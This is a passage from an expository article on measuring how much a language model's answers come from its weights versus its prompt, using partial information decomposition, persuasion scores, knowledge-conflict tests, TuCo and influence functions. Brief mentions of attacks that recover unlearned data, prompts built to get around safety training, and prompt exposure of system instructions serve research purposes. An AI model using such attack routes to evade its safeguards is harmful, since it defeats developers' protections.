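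On the first test, their retrained version of Doc-to-LoRA scored 29.6, only 42% of the score with the passage in the prompt. The two studies used different models and training data, but the form of the question also affects the scores. The scores in the table come from questions with an instruction to give only the answer. Without that instruction, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored 22.3 and the model reading the passage scored 22.6. Zhong and colleagues warn against taking such results as evidence of equal ability, because the scores mostly reflect answer length and format. A claim that an instruction or document has "nearly the same effect" in the weights therefore needs more than one kind of test.

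Using several documents causes further problems. When a model reads them in its prompt, its attention layers can largely ignore the irrelevant ones. Doc-to-LoRA adds all the adapters together before the model sees the question, and *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) reports that accuracy then collapses. An adapter can affect an answer even when its document is unrelated to the question. *Doc-to-Atom* (2026) also finds interference with unrelated questions and poorer recall of long documents. As a remedy, *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes combining the network's internal summaries of the documents first, then producing a single adapter from the result.

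If half the copies of a model had an adapter for an irrelevant document and the adapter changed their answers, a PID would count this interference as information from the weights. The same document in a prompt might provide no information.

### Who can read and change the rule

Even if the copying were perfect, the location of the rule would still matter to the company. Anyone with access to the system instructions can read the euro rule, edit it for customers in Poland, or delete it. Nobody can find a sentence about euros in the weights, so changing the behaviour there would usually take more training, and then tests to check that nothing else had changed.

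The decomposition reflects this difference. When the rule is in half the prompts, deleting it changes half the prices, while replacing one copy of the model with another changes nothing. When the rule is instead in the weights of half the copies, the currency depends on which copy is used, and the prompt has no rule to delete. As with monitoring for the trigger word, an engineer can use the unique information to tell whether to look in the prompt or the weights.

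This reply is good for finding out what someone would have to change, but less good for finding out where the behaviour came from. The company wrote the rule whether it is in the prompt or the weights, so a bit that is unique to the weights isn't evidence that the model developed the behaviour by itself.

Where a rule is stored also affects who can inspect it. Wang and colleagues note that keeping instructions in the prompt may expose them to users. Charakorn and colleagues consider safety instructions especially good candidates for moving into the weights, since they otherwise have to stay in the prompt throughout a model's use. Moving them could make it harder for an attacker to remove them, but the company would also have more difficulty checking them.

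Adapters complicate the distinction between readable prompts and unreadable weights. As *vSFT* (2026) points out, people can store and edit an adapter's content as text, and turn it into weights only when they need it. A company that kept the text could revise its euro rule almost as easily as it could revise a prompt, though it would still need to check that the new adapter followed the revised text. Doc-to-LoRA can also produce a compressed version of the calculations a model stores when it reads a document. This compressed version is neither readable text nor a change to the weights.

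A researcher interested in control could therefore define the sources by who supplies them. One source would be the original model, and the other everything the company adds, including prompts, adapters and further training. Moving the euro rule from half the prompts to half the copies would then leave the decomposition unchanged, with 1 bit unique to the company's additions. But the decomposition would no longer separate training from prompting.

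Jost points out in *Biological information* that a genome can leave out what the environment provides. Similarly, a developer doesn't need to train a rule into a model if every prompt will contain it. Context distillation instead trains the effect of a prompt into the weights, rather like the evolution of ostrich calluses that form before any friction.

Moving a text into the weights can still save computing resources, even when the prompt would reliably supply it, because a language model has to process its prompt in every conversation. In one of Charakorn and colleagues' tests, answering a question about a 128,000-token document took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the document in the prompt, and less than 0.05 gigabytes with an adapter.

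## Experiments that apply the decomposition to AI models

The examples so far started from known probabilities. In an experiment, researchers first have to reduce weights, prompts and outputs to something they can count, and then estimate the probabilities from a limited number of responses.

### Turning weights and text into categories

Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, so no experiment can sample more than a tiny fraction of the values they could take. The simplest solution is to let W be a label that records which model ran. The label loses no information about the weights, because each label in the population stands for one exact set of weights. But a label for n models can carry at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two models and 4.95 bits for 31.

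A researcher can also replace the label with a summary of the weights, such as the model's size or training set. A summary usually carries less information about the output than the label does.

Researchers also need to group prompts and outputs. They can label each text or convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm can then sort the embeddings into a fixed number of groups.

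Grouping can change the kind of information as well as the amount. Suppose both sources name the same city, which is equally likely to be Warsaw, Kraków, Paris or Lyon, and the output repeats it. The sources share 2 bits. If a researcher records only the country for one source, and only whether the city is a capital for the other, the example becomes the two-bit copy. BROJA then gives 1 bit unique to each source and no shared information.

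### Too few responses

Suppose 12 models each answer 10 yes/no questions once, and every answer is a coin flip, so the true information is 0 bits. Each combination of model and question occurs only once, so knowing both appears to determine the answer, and the estimate of I(W,P;Y) is nearly 1 bit. The estimates of I(W;Y) and I(P;Y) are only about 0.07 and 0.06 bits, because each model has 10 answers and each question has 12. Any non-negative measure would therefore give at least 0.87 bits of spurious synergy.

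Statisticians call this error finite-sample bias. It arises when researchers put the observed frequencies straight into the formulas. For a large number of responses N, the bias is approximately:

Bias in I(W,P;Y) ≈ (combinations of model and prompt − 1) × (output categories − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 100 responses per combination instead of one, the bias in the coin-flip example falls to about 0.007 bits. Most of this bias is still counted as synergy, because the biases in I(W;Y) and I(P;Y) are much smaller.

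Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that errors build up in estimates of synergy, because synergy is what remains after subtracting several large estimates. They recommend using estimators that correct for bias, reporting the number of samples, and comparing the result with a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce.

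In a crossed experiment, a researcher can make a null dataset by shuffling the answers to each prompt among the models. Shuffling leaves I(P;Y) unchanged but breaks any link between the model and the answer, so any remaining I(W;Y|P) is bias. For the coin flips, the shuffled data would also give nearly 1 bit, so the researcher would know not to trust the original result.

Riedl and Rosas also suggest running the whole procedure on cases with known answers, such as the XOR and AND gates, and repeating the analysis with a second PID measure that could give a different result.

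### Images and text

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) is the study that comes closest to separating a model's input from its learned expectations. It tests 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The sources are the image and the text, which includes the question and its answer options. The target is the model's answer, and the measure is BROJA.

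Each model ran three times on every question, once normally, once with the text replaced by random noise, and once with the image replaced by noise. Each run gave a probability for each option. Small neural networks then searched for the distribution Q used in BROJA. They were trained on three quarters of the questions, and the estimates came from the rest. Because BROJA takes a minimum, a search that stops too early overstates the unique information and understates the synergy.

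The models relied more on synergy in a test of general visual reasoning and in one that checks whether they report objects that aren't in the image. For questions about medical images and about relations between objects, more of the information was unique to the text. Models also differed on the general test, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy and Gemma3-4B had 0.17.

On the first two tests, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. They also tended to lose more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the images (correlations of 0.81 and 0.74), which is good evidence that the synergy figure reflects how much a model uses the image. These relationships were weaker on the other two tests.

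Without the image, a model can only guess from the text and what it learned in training. In one example, the models had to identify Massachusetts on a map, and Gemma guessed Vermont from the text alone. Xiu and colleagues interpret the text's unique information as a sign of these learned expectations. But they decompose each model separately, so the weights never vary and carry 0 bits, and the expectation is counted as information from the text that triggers it. Two models with opposite expectations could therefore have identical decompositions.

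The shared information and the image's unique information were small throughout. The design probably contributes to this, because the image-only input leaves out the question. In one published example, four models assigned every option a probability of 25% when given only the image.

Xiu and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with a second PID measure, but doing so might not have changed the results much. If the image alone carries almost no information about the answer, every non-negative measure gives nearly the same result. The information that the text provides alone counts as unique to the text, and the rest counts as synergy. The synergy is then close to the conditional mutual information I(image; answer | text), which doesn't depend on the choice of PID measure.

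They also followed two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 through training, saving four checkpoints from each of two stages. During the first stage, which trains only the part that connects the vision system to the language model, the synergy and the text's unique information both stayed low. Both rose in the second stage, when the model learned to follow instructions about images. Each checkpoint again has its own decomposition, so the stage of training isn't one of its sources.

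### Models before and after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses PID to check how well these methods work.

The two sources are a model's internal representations of the same text before and after unlearning. The target is whether the text belongs to the data the model was supposed to forget. The two versions of the model have different weights, but the study doesn't include the choice of version as a variable, and its target is a fact about the input rather than the model's output. The study therefore can't show how much an answer depends on the weights or the prompt.

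They call the shared information "residual knowledge" and the information unique to the original model "unlearned knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they trained two simple classifiers, one on each model's representations, to predict whether a text was in the data to be forgotten and to agree with each other. The more accurate the classifiers are under this constraint, the more information the two models share.

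These are the results in bits for a Llama model trained on facts about invented authors. The last column adds the other two:

| Unlearning method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The method found only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge in a model retrained without the data. This is a useful check, because such a model should have none.

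For every unlearning method, unique and shared information should add up to the same total, which is the information that the original model's representations carry. But the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Unless the original model or the test texts differed between methods, at least one sum must be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than RMU's entire residual knowledge.

Requiring the classifiers to agree can also miss information. Suppose each model's representation indicates correctly 90% of the time whether a text was in the data, and the errors are independent. BROJA gives 0.531 bits of shared information. But every combination of right and wrong indications occurs, so two classifiers could always agree only by ignoring their inputs, and the agreement requirement would give 0 bits. Goel and colleagues reduce this effect by penalising disagreement instead of forbidding it.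 However, someone worried about privacy needs to know everything the unlearned model retains, whether or not the original model shares it. Ordinary mutual information measures that total, without PID.

Residual knowledge helped predict which models were vulnerable. Goel and colleagues tested three families of models with two attacks that recover forgotten material. In all six comparisons, residual knowledge correlated more strongly with the attacks' success than a standard test for training data did. For example, when the attack fine-tuned Llama on harmless examples, the correlation was 0.60 for residual knowledge and 0.41 for the standard test. Goel and colleagues didn't report results for a second PID measure.

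### Successive steps of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often repeat themselves. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) presents SLIDER, a method for detecting this repetition. The sources are the current reasoning step and all earlier steps, and the target is the final answer.

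One piece of reasoning has no variation to measure, so SLIDER has to create some:

1. A language model rewrites the problem and its reasoning up to 50 times, changing only the numbers.
2. A small model converts the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts each of these three sets of embeddings into 10 groups.
4. A program calculates the BROJA decomposition from the resulting table of frequencies.

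The method then compares the shared information with the current step's unique information and the synergy:

Repetition index = Shared − η × max(Unique to the current step, Synergistic)

where η is a multiplier of at least 1. A positive index means that the step mostly repeats what came before.

Halder and colleagues tested the index on a benchmark in which the repeated steps are already marked. The index classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for a measure of text similarity and 48.4% for a measure of how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token.

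### What the groups do to the results

In one example, James runs a certain number of miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour, and the model has to work out how many hours he runs each week. The answer is always half the daily mileage, and the model repeats that mileage in its first step, so the first step determines the answer. Under any non-negative measure, an exact decomposition would therefore give later steps no unique information and no synergy.

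SLIDER nevertheless assigns 0.71 of unique information to the fourth step, which states the answer. This is possible because the embeddings and groups don't preserve the exact mileage. The score may still be useful, since a reader benefits from a step that states the answer. But it depends on both what the steps contain and what the embedding model makes easy to detect.

The number of groups matters too. In the fifth step, the model says that it will double-check and calculates the answer again in a different way. Halder and colleagues publish the decomposition of this step for three numbers of groups, and the last column applies the multiplier of 1.25 that they use for this example:

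| Groups per variable | Shared | Unique to step 5 | Synergistic | Repetition index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.008 |

They conclude that the overall pattern is stable, and shared information is indeed the largest part in every row. But with 20 groups, the index is slightly negative, so the method would no longer classify the double-check as repetition.

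Synergy rises with the number of groups, possibly in part because of finite-sample bias. Halder and colleagues used 1,000 samples for this example, while the table of frequencies has 1,000 cells with 10 groups per variable and 8,000 with 20.

Halder and colleagues had only about 50 samples per problem for the benchmark. If the three variables were unrelated and each had 10 equally common groups, the estimated total information from 50 samples would average about 2.8 bits instead of 0. Real steps and answers are closely related, so the bias may be smaller, but they describe no correction for it. A bias that affected every step equally would have little effect on the benchmark result, because they set the cut-off for the index on separate examples. It would matter much more for measuring how many bits a step contributes.

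SLIDER also counts the repetitive steps in each piece of reasoning. The average count rises with the length of the reasoning (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on school mathematics problems), partly because longer reasoning usually has more steps to count. A model fine-tuned on reasoning with lower counts reasoned more briefly and stayed about as accurate, at between 87% and 90%. Fine-tuning on shorter examples might have had the same effect. SLIDER's results, like those of the previous two studies, come from a single PID measure.

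### Attention heads and groups of agents

Other researchers have applied PID to attention heads, the units inside each of a model's attention layers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each head's output as a model wrote 100-token responses. They used an extension of PID for changes over time. The sources were the output sizes of two heads at one token, and the target was the output sizes of the same two heads at the next token.

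Pairs of heads in the middle layers had relatively more synergy, and pairs in the early and late layers had more shared information. The pattern appeared in several model families but not in untrained models. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random heads or to the heads with the most shared information did.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half the heads in a small model. Training the more synergistic half gave better results with reinforcement learning, but no significant difference with ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples. These interventions show that the heads matter for performance, which the decomposition couldn't have shown by itself.

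It is unclear which measure they used. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas report that they used minimum mutual information. The main text doesn't compare the two. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same extension of PID to pairs of components, to separate information that persists from information the components construct together.

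Researchers often call a system's behaviour "emergent" when the whole seems to be more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas argue that the word should apply only if PID shows that the parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. This would make claims of emergence testable, but it sets a low bar. In the earlier tadpole example, the effects of low food and low water add, but there is still some synergy, so this would count as emergence.

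In an experiment by Riedl, ten AI agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Synergy between pairs of agents was above zero after a correction for bias. The combination of synergy and shared information predicted a group's success, but neither did by itself.

This is the only one of these studies known to have checked its results with other measures, namely minimum mutual information and Williams and Beer's measure. The check is limited because neither measure can give less shared information or synergy than BROJA. A measure that can give lower values, such as Hi-Fi, would have been a harder test.

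### An experiment with weights and prompts as the sources

No published study appears to use weights or training data as one source and prompts as the other. The existing studies use these variables instead:

| Study | Sources | Target | Second PID measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text | Model's answer | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Representations before and after unlearning | Whether the text was in the data to be forgotten | No |
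| Halder and colleagues | Earlier steps and current step | Final answer | No |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Two attention heads | The same heads at the next token | Not in the main text |
| Riedl's agents, described by Riedl and Rosas | Two agents' current states | The same agents' later states | Yes |

Reusing existing data might be the quickest way to fill the gap. If the individual answers from Fouilhé and colleagues' 2026 experiment on capital cities are available, researchers could group the prompts by wording and label each answer as the memorized capital, the capital given in the prompt, or something else. That would give a decomposition for the 31 models in the experiment, but it couldn't separate the effect of training data from the effects of other differences between the models, such as size.

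A small new experiment could do so. Suppose a researcher invents 10 countries and writes two training sets that give them different capitals. The researcher then fine-tunes copies of one small model, four on each set, with a different random seed for each copy. These are the numbers the experiment would need:

| Part of the experiment | Choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 training sets × 4 seeds | 8 |
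| Prompts | 10 countries × 3 versions | 30 |
| Responses | 40 from each model to each prompt | 9,600 |
| Output categories | First set's capital, second set's capital, other | 3 |

One version of each prompt includes the capital from the first set, another includes the capital from the second set, and a third contains only the question. Every model gets every prompt.

If the models always gave the capital they learned in training, the weights would have 1 bit of unique information and the other parts of the decomposition would be 0.

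Suppose instead that the models repeat the capital if the prompt states one, and otherwise give the one they learned. BROJA would then give 0.585 bits unique to the prompt, 0.082 bits shared, 0.333 bits of synergy and nothing unique to the weights. A third of the answers come from training, but someone who knows only the model can't tell whether the prompt will override what the model learned, so most of training's contribution counts as synergy.

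The choice of measure would matter little here, because any non-negative measure would put the weights' unique information between 0 and 0.082 bits. The researcher should still report these limits and the result for a second measure, since the choice will probably matter more for real models.

With 9,600 responses, the bias in the total could be up to about 0.04 bits if the researcher kept all 8 models and 30 prompts separate. Grouping the models by training set and the prompts by version would reduce the bias to less than 0.001 bits. To find how much information comes from the seeds, the researcher could subtract I(W;Y) for the two training sets from I(W;Y) for the eight models, after correcting for bias.

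Collecting more responses from the same eight models wouldn't make up for having so few models. Four seeds per training set give only a rough idea of what other training runs would produce. The researcher could leave out one model at a time and repeat the calculation. If the results changed a lot, the experiment would need more fine-tuned models.

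## Other measures of reliance on training and on context

A PID requires a population of models, but many people have only one model and may want to know whether a false document will mislead it or which training documents influenced an answer. Researchers have developed measures for such questions, and one of these measures is a sum of two PID parts.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores for a model that reads a short context and then answers a fixed question. The persuasion score measures how much one context c changes the model's answers:

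Persuasion(c) = Σ p(a|c) log₂[p(a|c)/p(a)]

Here p(a|c) is the probability of answer a after that context, and p(a) is its average probability over all the contexts. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score, which equals the mutual information between the context C and the answer A:

Susceptibility = Σ p(c) Persuasion(c) = I(C;A)

Suppose you ask a model for the capital of Poland, after first stating half the time that it is Warsaw and half the time that it is London. The model always answers Warsaw after the true statement, and is equally likely to answer Warsaw or London after the false one, so it answers Warsaw 3/4 of the time overall. The true statement's persuasion score is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits and the false one's is 0.208 bits. The susceptibility is their average, 0.311 bits.

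The true statement scores higher, even though the model would probably have said Warsaw anyway, because the baseline is the average over contexts, not the model's answers without any context. Suppose the model says Warsaw 90% of the time without a context, and London otherwise. Using those answers as the baseline gives more intuitive scores, 0.152 bits for the true statement and 0.737 for the false one. But their average, 0.444 bits, is no longer the mutual information.

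Du and colleagues tested the scores on six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. For each of 122 relations, such as a country's official language, they used 600 contexts and 100 entities, half real and half invented. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the real entities were significantly less susceptible than the invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes/no. The smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities.

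Pythia's training data are public, so Du and colleagues could also count how often each entity appeared near the relevant answer. More frequent pairs tended to be less susceptible, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity seems to matter but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A high persuasion score doesn't mean that the model gave the answer in the context. Contexts that led the model to agree with them had significantly higher scores than the others for only 59% of open queries and 34% of yes/no queries. A model that answers at random regardless of context has a susceptibility score of 0, so a low score doesn't show that the model learned anything.

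### Susceptibility as a sum of two parts

For one model, susceptibility is the information that the prompt carries about the output when the weights are fixed. (The question is also fixed, so P is just the context.) If you average it over a population of models, you get a conditional mutual information that the PID equations already contain:

I(P;Y|W) = Unique to P + Synergistic

This sum is the same under every PID measure, so anyone who has susceptibility scores for several models on the same contexts can calculate it by averaging them.

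Average susceptibility doesn't separate information unique to the prompt from synergistic information. Suppose that in one population, one model repeats a yes or no in its prompt and the other reverses it, while in a second population both models repeat it. Every model has a susceptibility of 1 bit, but that bit is entirely synergistic in the first population and unique to the prompt in the second. Telling them apart also requires I(P;Y), which can be calculated by pooling the two models' answers within each population. It is 0 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second.

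The matching quantity for the weights is I(W;Y|P), or BALD. It contains the same synergy as I(P;Y|W), so adding the two as the contributions of training and context would count the synergy twice. Both leave out the shared information, so they are 0 when the two sources are identical.

Subtracting them does work, because the synergy cancels. Under any PID measure, the difference is how much more unique information one source has than the other.

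### Persuasion towards a particular answer

The persuasion score doesn't show which way the answers moved. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fixed this with a targeted persuasion score:

Targeted persuasion = distance to target without the context − distance to target with it

The distance is the least work needed to turn the model's answer probabilities into the target's, where moving probability between similar answers can take less work. Suppose a model rates a film 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, and then 7 after reading a good review. If the target is 9, the distance falls from 6/9 to 2/9, so the score is 6/9 − 2/9 = 0.44. The score would have been negative if the rating had fallen.

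In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film. The negative review had more effect when it came at the beginning or end than in the middle. The models' most probable ratings did not show this pattern, so a test that only counts changed answers would have missed it.

The targeted score needs a finite list of possible answers. It also has no counterpart in a PID, because movements towards and away from the target cancel out when averaged.

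### Knowledge-conflict tests

The most common way to compare a model's reliance on memory and on context is to contradict a fact it learned in training and count how often its answer changes. The test with false capitals used this method. The resulting figure is easy to understand but depends heavily on how the experimenter creates the conflict.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, points to two well-known studies that seem to disagree. In a 2021 study, models kept their memorized answers about 47% of the time, while in a later one they followed the context about 96% of the time. The earlier study replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. The later one used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

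Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 facts, mostly about films and books. These are the percentages of answers that followed a false statement in the prompt:

| Model | False statement alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
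| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The last column covers only 100 of the facts. When told instead to use only the document, every model did so every time.

Many of the facts were obscure, so the models often had no correct memory to override. Without the false statement, Claude answered 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in a version where the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it followed the false statement about 98% of the time whether that answer had been right or wrong.

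Once models had committed to an answer, they switched less often when the fact was well known. Claude switched for 95.3% of the most obscure facts and 71.7% of the best known. How often people had edited the entity's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of whether facts about it change, made no difference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 keynote paper, reports instead that whether a fact changes or is disputed predicts persuasion better than its popularity does, and that models are harder to persuade about facts that change or are disputed. The disagreement may come from the questions, since the facts about films and books rarely change.

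In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) compared questions about news events before and after a model's training cutoff, because training can't have supplied the answers to the later ones. They wrote passages containing false answers to these questions. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its cutoff and 92.0% of the time for later ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. The two sets contain different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training protects these models against false passages.

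An instruction can remove much of that protection. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline to answer. On the earlier events, this raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%. It also lowered accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Warning models about misleading passages and telling them to prioritize their own knowledge restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost to the checking instruction.

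Irrelevant text can change how often a model follows its context. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the rate at which a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but it lowered the rate in some other models by more than 25 percentage points. They conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a stable property of a model.

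Models can also find information in the context without using it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests models on phrases with a literal and a figurative meaning, in contexts that support the less expected one. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the relevant evidence 98.9% of the time, but chose the meaning that the evidence supported only 80.6% of the time.

Researchers have begun to look inside models for the difference between relying on training and relying on context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B favoured the context's answer in 88% of conflicts between the two on one dataset. Scrambling one component of the model's internal activity in four layers cut this to 37%, while the model's accuracy on questions about cities, answered from memory, stayed at 100%. On a second dataset of conflicts, the rate fell only from 98% to 85%.

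The results of conflict tests don't translate directly into a PID. Suppose every prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, and half the models ignore the prompt and answer Warsaw, while half follow it and answer London. The conflict test gives 50% reliance on context. A PID assigns the whole bit to the weights, because the prompt never varies and only the model changes the answer. If half the prompts gave the correct capital instead, this would be the AND gate, since a London answer would need both a false prompt and a model that follows it.

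### How training affects reliance on context

A developer can change how much a model relies on context by changing its training data. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight documents, and varied how many of the documents were about the right subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better on test questions that came with helpful documents, but worse on those that came with none or with misleading ones.

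Their explanation is that weights and context can carry the same information, so a model that can read something has less need to memorize it. They prove that, for a given error rate, the minimum information about a task that the weights must hold can't increase as the context gets longer, because the model could always ignore the extra text. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this minimum. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that models do memorize less.

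### Context influence

Conflict tests and susceptibility scores summarise many answers. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know how much of a single response came from its context. If a model reads someone's address and then repeats it, the context may have leaked, but the model may also have known the address from training. Their measure compares the probability of each token with and without a piece of the context:

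Context influence = |log₂ p(token | full context) − log₂ p(token | context without the piece)|

The score for a response is the sum of its tokens' scores. If the model's probability of giving the right street name is 0.9 with the address in its prompt and 0.3 without it, the influence is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the probability is the same either way, the influence is 0. When the "piece" is the whole context, the formula gives the size of the pointwise information, measured against the model's answers without context.

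Ignoring the sign makes sense for privacy, because either kind of change could reveal something about the context. But it means the scores don't add up to an amount of information. If the context doubles the probability of one token and halves that of the next, the influence is 2 bits, although the probability of the pair hasn't changed.

Removing one piece at a time also gives misleading scores when pieces overlap or are needed together. If the address appears twice in the context, removing either copy may change nothing, so both get a score near 0. If the model needs two pieces to work out the address, each gets full credit. Conditional mutual information has the same problem.

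A related score measures how much a model relies on the general frequency of words, which is one of the simplest things it learns in training. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), this reliance drops quickly as a passage provides more information, then levels off. The reliance depends on the information in the passage and not just its length.

### The contribution of fine-tuning

In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of one prompt. Their method compares two stages of training, rather than training with the prompt, and it needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

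Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to a running total. TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, splits up what each layer adds:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt.
2. At each layer, feed the same running total to the matching layer of the pre-trained model. What that layer would add is the pre-training component.
3. Subtract this from what the fine-tuned layer actually adds. The remainder is the fine-tuning component.
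4. Add up each component over all the layers, for the last token of the prompt, and compare the sizes of the two sums.

TuCo = size of fine-tuning sum / (size of pre-training sum + size of fine-tuning sum)

Suppose, using single numbers instead of vectors, that the two layers of a fine-tuned model add 4 and 6, while the pre-trained layers would have added 3 and 5. The fine-tuning sum is (4 − 3) + (6 − 5) = 2, the pre-training sum is 3 + 5 = 8, and TuCo is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2.

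Nuti and colleagues found that TuCo was much lower for ordinary web text than for chat, as you would expect if fine-tuning mainly teaches models to chat. It was also lower for prompts designed to get around safety training. Making the fine-tuning component larger or smaller changed what the models did, which is good evidence that the component affects their behaviour. For example, making it 25% larger raised a Llama model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

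If fine-tuning changes an early layer and a later pre-trained layer then responds differently, TuCo counts the later response as pre-training. TuCo compares the sizes of vectors, so a TuCo of 0.2 doesn't mean that 20% of the information in the answer came from fine-tuning. To get a measure in bits, you could treat the pre-trained and fine-tuned models as a population of two and calculate I(W;Y|P).

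### Tracing an output to training data

None of these measures identifies what in the training data was responsible for an output. Training-data attribution tries to do so, most often with influence functions. An influence function estimates how much a model's loss on a test example z′ would change if someone removed a training example z and retrained the model. For a language model, the loss is its average surprise at the text. The formula is:

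Influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on an example changes with each weight. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. If the curve is shallow, removing an example shifts the weights further. A positive result means that removing z would make the model worse on z′.

Suppose a model is one number, and training sets it to the mean of three examples, 2, 4 and 9, so the model is 5. The loss is half the squared error, which for a test value of 10 is 12.5. If you remove the 9 and retrain, the model becomes 3 and the loss rises by 12, to 24.5. The influence function estimates this rise without retraining. The gradients are 5 − 10 = −5 for the test value and 5 − 9 = −4 for the removed example, and H is 1, so the formula gives 20. Dividing by the number of examples gives an estimated rise of 6.7. The estimate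 has the right sign but is too small, because removing one example in three isn't a small change. It would be much closer with thousands of examples.

The formula is hard to apply to real models because each gradient can have billions of entries and H has a row and a column for every weight. It also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from statistics in the 1970s to deep learning in 2017 and large language models in 2023. In the 2023 work, Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible by approximating H. The influential examples they found seemed to resemble the query more in surface features than in meaning.

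The calculation has since come to need less compute. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four graphics chips. But they scored only 512 training sequences, and a full training set would contain billions. To check accuracy, they retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 sequences in turn. The best method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual changes in loss.

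A method can predict small changes in loss and still fail to find the text a model learned something from. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. For queries that a model could answer only if it had been trained on those sentences, they checked the ten training sentences that each method ranked as most influential. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ranked sentences showed the pattern, but for another, at most 30% did. For facts, the best result was 35% overall and 26% in the model trained on Wikipedia.

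Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, a sentence might mention only Paris. Small models may learn facts partly from such sentences. Removing all the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned one, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-supported facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. These were small models with a single training seed, and larger ones may behave differently.

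Repetition is another problem. If a hundred documents state the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the fact from them as a group. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy makes attribution methods perform worse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers filter or reweight the data.

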